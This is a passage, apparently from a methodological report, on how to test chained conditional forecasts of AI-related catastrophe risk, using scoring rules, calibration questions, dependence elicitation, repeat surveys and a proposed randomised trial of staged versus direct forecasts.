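The squared penalty from the election experiment also works for a conditional forecast, except that the organiser scores P(B given A) only if A happens and otherwise discards it. Suppose an estimator believes the probability is q but states p. Their expected penalty is

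P(A) × [q × (1 − p)² + (1 − q) × p²]

which is lowest when p equals q, however unlikely A is. Discarding forecasts therefore gives nobody a reason to misstate their beliefs. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, distinguish between rewarding honesty and rewarding quality, and this rule guarantees only the first. An honest estimator can still know very little.

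The larger problem is that most conditional forecasts are never scored. In the hospital example, the organiser could score the break-in forecast in half of years and the outage forecast in a tenth. With six stages at even odds, the last forecast would be scored once in 32 attempts, so 100 such pathways would yield 100 scores for the first stage and about three for the last. Yet the last stages are often the ones in dispute, as they were between Carlsmith and the superforecasters.

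If an estimator gives one probability assuming A and another assuming not A, one of the two can always be scored. When A is rare, though, that will nearly always be the one assuming not A, which shows how well the estimator understands hospitals without AI-assisted attackers. Asking about many hospitals at once, or about a milder, more frequent event such as a one-hour outage, helps more. But someone who judges short outages well may still misjudge long ones, because long outages depend on backups that short ones never test.

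### A ten-stage forecast, three years on

One well-known chained forecast can be checked against what happens by 2043. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) entered *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* in an Open Philanthropy contest, which defined AGI roughly as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They estimated the probability of each stage, conditional on the earlier ones.

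| Stage, by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
| A way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Cheap, good robots at scale | 60% |
| Massive growth in chip production and power | 46% |
| No derailment by human regulation | 70% |
| No derailment by AI-caused delay | 90% |
| No derailment by war | 70% |
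| No derailment by pandemics | 90% |
| No derailment by severe depressions | 95% |
| Product | 0.4% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiply their probabilities correctly. They concede that a product of ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but deny making the two errors that critics of such forecasts look for, saying that their stages are general enough to cover the alternative paths and that their answers really are conditional. For example, they expect a world on track for AGI to build chip factories much faster than today, but also to face a higher risk of war and regulation.

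By December 2026, none of the ten stages had clearly succeeded or failed. The five about derailment can't succeed before the deadline, because a war could still come in 2042. AI has advanced faster than most forecasters expected, notably on the FrontierMath benchmark, which favours a probability above 60 per cent for the first stage, on software. But success at mathematics doesn't show that AI systems can learn every valuable job, and it isn't evidence about robots. Regulation has also arrived, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected, but the regulation stage fails only if the rules delay transformative AGI beyond 2043.

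Several stages are worded in ways that make them hard to score. An observer could measure the cost of an hour's work, but people could argue for years about whether someone has invented "algorithms for transformative AGI". The most reliable test of that stage may be the arrival of transformative AGI, which would also settle every other stage.

Even if fast progress in AI made the first three stages certain, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's total would be only 10.4 per cent with the other seven figures unchanged. Anyone who thinks transformative AGI is likely by 2043 therefore also has to dispute their figures for robots, chips or derailment. They say that a total above 10 per cent requires probabilities that feel unreasonably high. The average would have to be 79 per cent per stage, compared with their 58 per cent. How unreasonable 79 per cent seems depends partly on the number of stages.

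The result in 2043 will be strong evidence only if transformative AGI has arrived. The contest's judges had put the probability of that at between 10 and 45 per cent. If it has arrived, the result will favour a forecast of 10 per cent over one of 0.4 per cent by 25 to 1. If it hasn't, the result will favour 0.4 per cent over 10 per cent by only 1.1 to 1, and over 45 per cent by 1.8 to 1, which is too weak to show that the ten stages were well judged.

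### Comparing one part with records or a trial

A total that includes AI can't be checked against past records, but an organiser can test the same model by setting AI help to zero and comparing the yearly harm it predicts with history. Murray and colleagues suggest a similar check for later years. If a model predicts ten times the usual damage and the yearly harm figures don't change, the model needs a review.

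The records are often too rough for a strict test. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The FBI's complaint centre recorded $16.6 billion in 2024, about a thirtieth as much, because it counts only reported losses. A modeller who can choose between these figures after seeing the model's total can make very different models look accurate, so the organiser should state which record will be used before the total is calculated. The comparison will also get harder if, as Jackson and colleagues expect, attacks without AI become difficult to identify as attackers adopt AI.

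A randomised trial can test the effect of AI directly. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks relevant to reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, and others also had AI models from mid-2025. Before the results came in, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the share of each group that would complete all three tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

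| | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Median of 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median of 17 virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The percentages correspond to about five successes in one group and four in the other. Those counts are enough to reject the median forecast of 27 per cent, but the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit from AI. The results also provide little evidence about the much stronger models released since.

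Parry and colleagues had also asked for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. The median was 0.3 per cent, and the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent. Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2 per cent. Most of the forecasters had overestimated the success of novices with AI, typically by a factor of five, but correcting this cut the median total by only a third.

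Some of that gap is reasonable, because the outbreak question covers laboratory accidents as well as attacks, and an accident at a professional laboratory doesn't depend on what novices can do. Still, people who had judged the trial well did not hold very different views of the overall risk. The 15 most accurate forecasters had a median of 0.18 per cent before they saw the results. Forecasting one testable part accurately is therefore weak evidence about the total when most of the disagreement is about other parts.

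### Asking again when a condition comes true

An estimator who gives an outcome a 1.5 per cent probability if A happens should still give it about 1.5 per cent once A has happened, unless they have learned something else in the meantime. The organiser can test this long before the final outcome is known.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* offers a nearly ideal opportunity for this test. In this 2025 study, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then revised their estimates for a series of hypothetical AI abilities and safeguards. The table gives the experts' medians.

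| Condition | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median respondent thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model already matched them when the researchers tested it in April 2025. The unconditional estimate of 0.3 per cent was therefore out of date almost as soon as the panel gave it, because it rested on a mistaken belief about when the condition would hold. Readers who see only that estimate can't correct for the mistake, because they need the conditional answers to do so.

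If one person gave both figures, they could consistently put the chance of AI passing the virology test by the date in the question at no more than 20 per cent, since 0.2 × 1.5 per cent already equals the overall risk of 0.3 per cent. If they put that chance at 10 per cent, the risk without such an AI model would be 0.17 per cent. The published figures are medians, so this is only a rough check, but it fits with a panel that expected AI to pass the test years later.

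The institute does not seem to have asked the same people again. The trial forecasts offer a hint, because Parry and colleagues surveyed their panel after o3 had matched the virologists. If the condition implied a risk of 1.5 per cent, an informed panel should have given a similar figure, but the median was 0.3 per cent. But these were different people using a slightly broader definition of the outbreak, and some may not have known about o3's result. The first panel may also have imagined an AI model that would help attackers in the laboratory, while the second may have seen that a high test score didn't guarantee this.

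An organiser can get a clearer answer by asking the original estimators for a new estimate within weeks of the condition coming true. The estimators would answer before seeing their old figure, then say what else they have learned since giving it. A higher answer would suggest that they updated too little when the condition was only hypothetical, as people did in the election experiment. A lower answer would suggest that the condition was a poor sign of the outcome they feared. If the answers match, the organiser can trust the estimators' other conditional forecasts more, although a person can be consistently wrong.

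### Questions with known answers

Calibration questions, called "seed" questions in Cooke's classical method, test the estimators immediately. Experts give their 5th, 50th and 95th percentile estimates for each quantity. These three figures create four bins, and over many questions the true values should fall in them 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent of the time.

The score measures how far the actual shares are from these. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the calculation as

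T = 2N × [s₁ ln(s₁ ÷ p₁) + … + s₄ ln(s₄ ÷ p₄)]

where N is the number of questions, s is the share of true values in a bin and p is the share that should be there. The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance, according to a standard chi-squared distribution. It works out as follows for 20 questions, if the misses are evenly divided between high and low.

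| True values outside the expert's 90 per cent ranges | Calibration score |
|---|---|
| 2 of 20 | 1.00 |
| 4 of 20 | 0.62 |
| 6 of 20 | 0.10 |
| 10 of 20 | 0.0001 |

In 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, fewer than a third of individual experts were statistically accurate, according to *Expert Elicitation*. An expert's weight is their statistical accuracy score multiplied by a measure of how narrow their ranges are. The accuracy scores fall so steeply that one or two people can end up with nearly all the weight.

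It is harder to tell whether these weights help on new questions. A real test would need the answers to the questions the study was meant to settle, and Colson and Cooke say in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* that such a test is rarely possible. Researchers instead divide the calibration questions, using about 80 per cent to set the weights and the rest to test them. With ten questions, there are 45 ways to choose the eight that set the weights, and researchers average the results over all of them.

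Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, did this for 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 questions. Performance weights had a better combined score than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies, which would happen by chance less than once in five million times. The gain came from narrower ranges, as average calibration was slightly worse, at 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weights. Cooke and colleagues also shuffled the answers at random among the members of each panel. Differences in skill were much larger in the real panels than in the shuffled ones, so good scores were not just luck.

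This is strong evidence that people who do well on some questions in a field tend to do well on similar ones. It is much weaker evidence about how well they answer questions on AI catastrophes, which don't resemble any question with a known answer. Most stages also either happen or don't, and it takes many such events to test a probability. If someone gives each of 25 events a 20 per cent chance, about five should happen, but any number from two to eight would be unremarkable. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe's objection that ten questions can't show whether an expert is calibrated. They calculated that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements.

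Related questions reduce the information further, because a single surprise, such as a year of unusually fast AI progress, can make a well-calibrated expert miss most of them. Calleo shows that Cooke's score treats such misses as independent, so it underrates good experts. In simulations, a test that should have rejected 5 per cent of calibrated experts rejected up to 68 per cent. In three real studies, 18 to 21 questions provided about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

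Adding more questions of the same kind soon stops helping. If every pair of questions has an underlying correlation of at least 0.25, then by Calleo's formula they give no more information than about 15 independent questions, however many the organiser asks. For the hospital pathway, a mix of questions about phishing, recovery times, software flaws and police reports would be better than 40 questions about one year's AI progress.

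### Known answers about dependence

An expert who passes these tests may still misjudge how stages are correlated. Morales-Nápoles, Hanea and Worm (2014), in *Experimental results about the assessments of conditional rank correlations by experts*, tested this kind of judgment with 14 graduate students and researchers in Delft. The participants judged how sulphur dioxide emissions from groups of power stations were related to fine particles in the air in Alabama. The experimenters knew the correct correlations because they had generated the data from two models, one fitted to real measurements and the other with altered relationships.

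Some questions resembled those in a chained estimate. For example, participants estimated how often particles were above their median when emissions from one area were above theirs. They then added a second area, a third, and so on, up to five conditions. In other questions, they estimated one rank correlation directly and then the ratios of the others to it.

| | Average error, real relationships | Average error, altered relationships |
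|---|---|---|
| Conditional probabilities | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Ratios of correlations | 0.23 | 0.46 |

These are large errors on a scale from −1 to 1. When two quantities are unrelated, an error of 0.43 amounts to answering 65 out of 100 when the correct answer is 50. Errors also tended to grow with the number of conditions, although this was statistically significant in only one of the four cases. Being good at stating uncertainty didn't guarantee being good at judging dependence. The study was a small pilot with a technical subject, so it is weak evidence of how cybersecurity experts would do on familiar attacks, but it gives no reason to assume that experts with good calibration scores also judge dependence well.

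Dependence therefore needs its own score. Morales Nápoles's *Measuring Experts' performance in assessing dependence* uses a score that compares an expert's whole table of correlations with the correct one. The score equals 1 only if the two tables are identical, and it is low if the expert misses the strong correlations. A simpler summary such as the determinant, which condenses the table into a single number, can mislead because an expert who mistakes a correlation of 0.9 for −0.9 can get the same number as someone who has everything right.

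Weighting experts by their dependence scores gave better results than relying on individual experts. An organiser could build a similar test from past attacks by asking estimators how many of 100 intruders who got past one defence also got past the next. The incident records already contain the answers, which few estimators will have seen.

### Tests that need no outcomes

The remaining tests check the answers themselves for faults. The coherence checks and the comparison of each person's product with their direct total require the least effort. An organiser who followed the earlier advice will already have done these.

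Repeating some of the questions a month later shows how much of an answer is noise. If an estimator's total moves from 4 to 8 per cent without new evidence, a twofold difference between two estimators may mean nothing, and a report that gives the total to two digits is too precise. People remember round numbers, so the organiser should repeat the stage questions in a different order and calculate the total again. An estimator can be consistent without being accurate, for example by answering 50 per cent every time.

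Splitting the same pathway in another way is more demanding. The original hospital chain runs forward in time, but the same joint probability also follows from running it backward:

| Split | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | AI help 0.5 × break-in 0.2 × long outage 0.4 | 4% |
| Backward | Long outage by any means 0.044 × share involving AI help 0.91 | 4% |

The backward version draws on different knowledge. Hospitals record their long outages, and investigators may know how often they find signs of AI use. If one group of estimators gets 4 per cent forward and another gets 0.5 per cent backward, at least one group is wrong, and comparing the break-in rates that each version implies may show where the estimates diverge. Agreement between two groups that have never discussed the question is among the best internal evidence available, though it is weaker evidence if both groups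 have read the same reports.

Sensitivity analysis measures how much the total would change if one answer were different. In a simple product, doubling any stage's probability doubles the total, so a stage's influence depends on how much its probability could plausibly vary. The three hospital estimators gave figures for AI help that differed by a factor of 12, compared with 3 for the break-in and 2.5 for the outage.

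Workshop participants also suggested that Jackson and colleagues use Shapley values to rank the stages. The analyst changes the stages one at a time from a low set of answers to a high one, records how much each change adds to the total, and averages each stage's additions over every possible order. The second hospital estimator's total was 0.1 per cent and the third's was 9 per cent. Of the 8.9 percentage points between them, AI help accounts for 4.1, the break-in for 2.6 and the outage for 2.2. If this ranking stays the same for other pairs of estimators, a decision to study AI help first does not depend on which estimator is right. But the ranking can be stable even if every estimator's total is ten times too high.

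Organisers can test a reviewer as well as the estimators. SaferAI mixed three falsified values into a set of twelve and showed them to an expert, who rejected all three. This is better than asking an expert whether a model looks sensible, because a reviewer who approves everything would fail. But a reviewer who notices only half of all false values would still have a one in eight chance of rejecting all three. The test is also easier to pass if the false values are far from the originals, because a value such as a 99 per cent break-in rate is obviously wrong. A reviewer who shares the estimators' mistaken beliefs will approve the errors those beliefs caused.

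A more convincing version would use at least ten reviewers and include false values with errors of several sizes, some too high and some too low. The organiser would report how many genuine values the reviewers rejected as well as how many false ones they caught. If reviewers reliably notice a tenfold error but not a threefold one, their approval means a value is probably within a factor of ten.

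### A trial of staged against direct forecasts

None of these tests settles whether multiplying stages gives better totals than asking for the total directly. A randomised trial could do so for ordinary events that resolve within a year, such as a bill passing a committee and two chambers and then being signed, a team winning several knockout rounds, or a disclosed software flaw leading to a working exploit and then a recorded attack. The organisers should draw the events from public lists by a fixed rule, so that they can't choose ones that favour either method.

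Each forecaster would answer some questions directly and others in stages, assigned at random. A separate group would estimate the total directly and then estimate each stage, to test whether averaging the direct total with the one calculated from the stages helps. Some events should have three stages and others six or more, and the final outcomes should range from rare to likely. The trial could then test the prediction that splitting a question into stages helps with rare outcomes and makes the total too low for likely ones.

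The main measure would be the squared penalty for each method's average total, scored on the final event. This uses every forecast, including those for pathways that fail at the first stage. Suppose one method is right on average and the other is off by d, for events that happen with frequency q. The trial then needs roughly 31 × q × (1 − q) ÷ d² independent events to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 per cent significance level.

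| True frequency | Better method says | Worse method says | Events needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 35% | 220 |
| 20% | 20% | 30% | 500 |
| 1% | 1% | 3% | 780 |

The main comparison could use 500 events and 250 people. Each person would forecast 40 events, 20 by each method, giving ten forecasts per method for every event. Recruiting more people would not make up for having fewer events, because everyone who forecasts an event is scored against the same outcome. The events should also come from many fields, or one surprising election could decide hundreds of them.

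Rare events need a separate analysis because the squared penalty barely distinguishes between small probabilities. If an event happens, forecasts of 0.1 and 1 per cent receive penalties of 0.998 and 0.980. A logarithmic penalty, the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, separates them more clearly, at 6.9 and 4.6. It is infinite if a forecaster gave zero probability to an event that happens, so the forecasting form should not accept zero.

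Staged forecasts could do better on bills and football tournaments and still not work for AI catastrophes, where the stages are less familiar and nobody can look up how often similar pathways succeed. But if they did worse even on these easier cases, there would be little reason to prefer them for AI catastrophes, except to find out where people disagree.

It is unclear whether anyone has run such a trial. The earlier experiments on splitting tested estimates of quantities or weighted averages, and did not check a product of several conditional forecasts against real events. Jackson and colleagues call for experiments that validate parts of AI risk models and describe this kind of work as underexplored.
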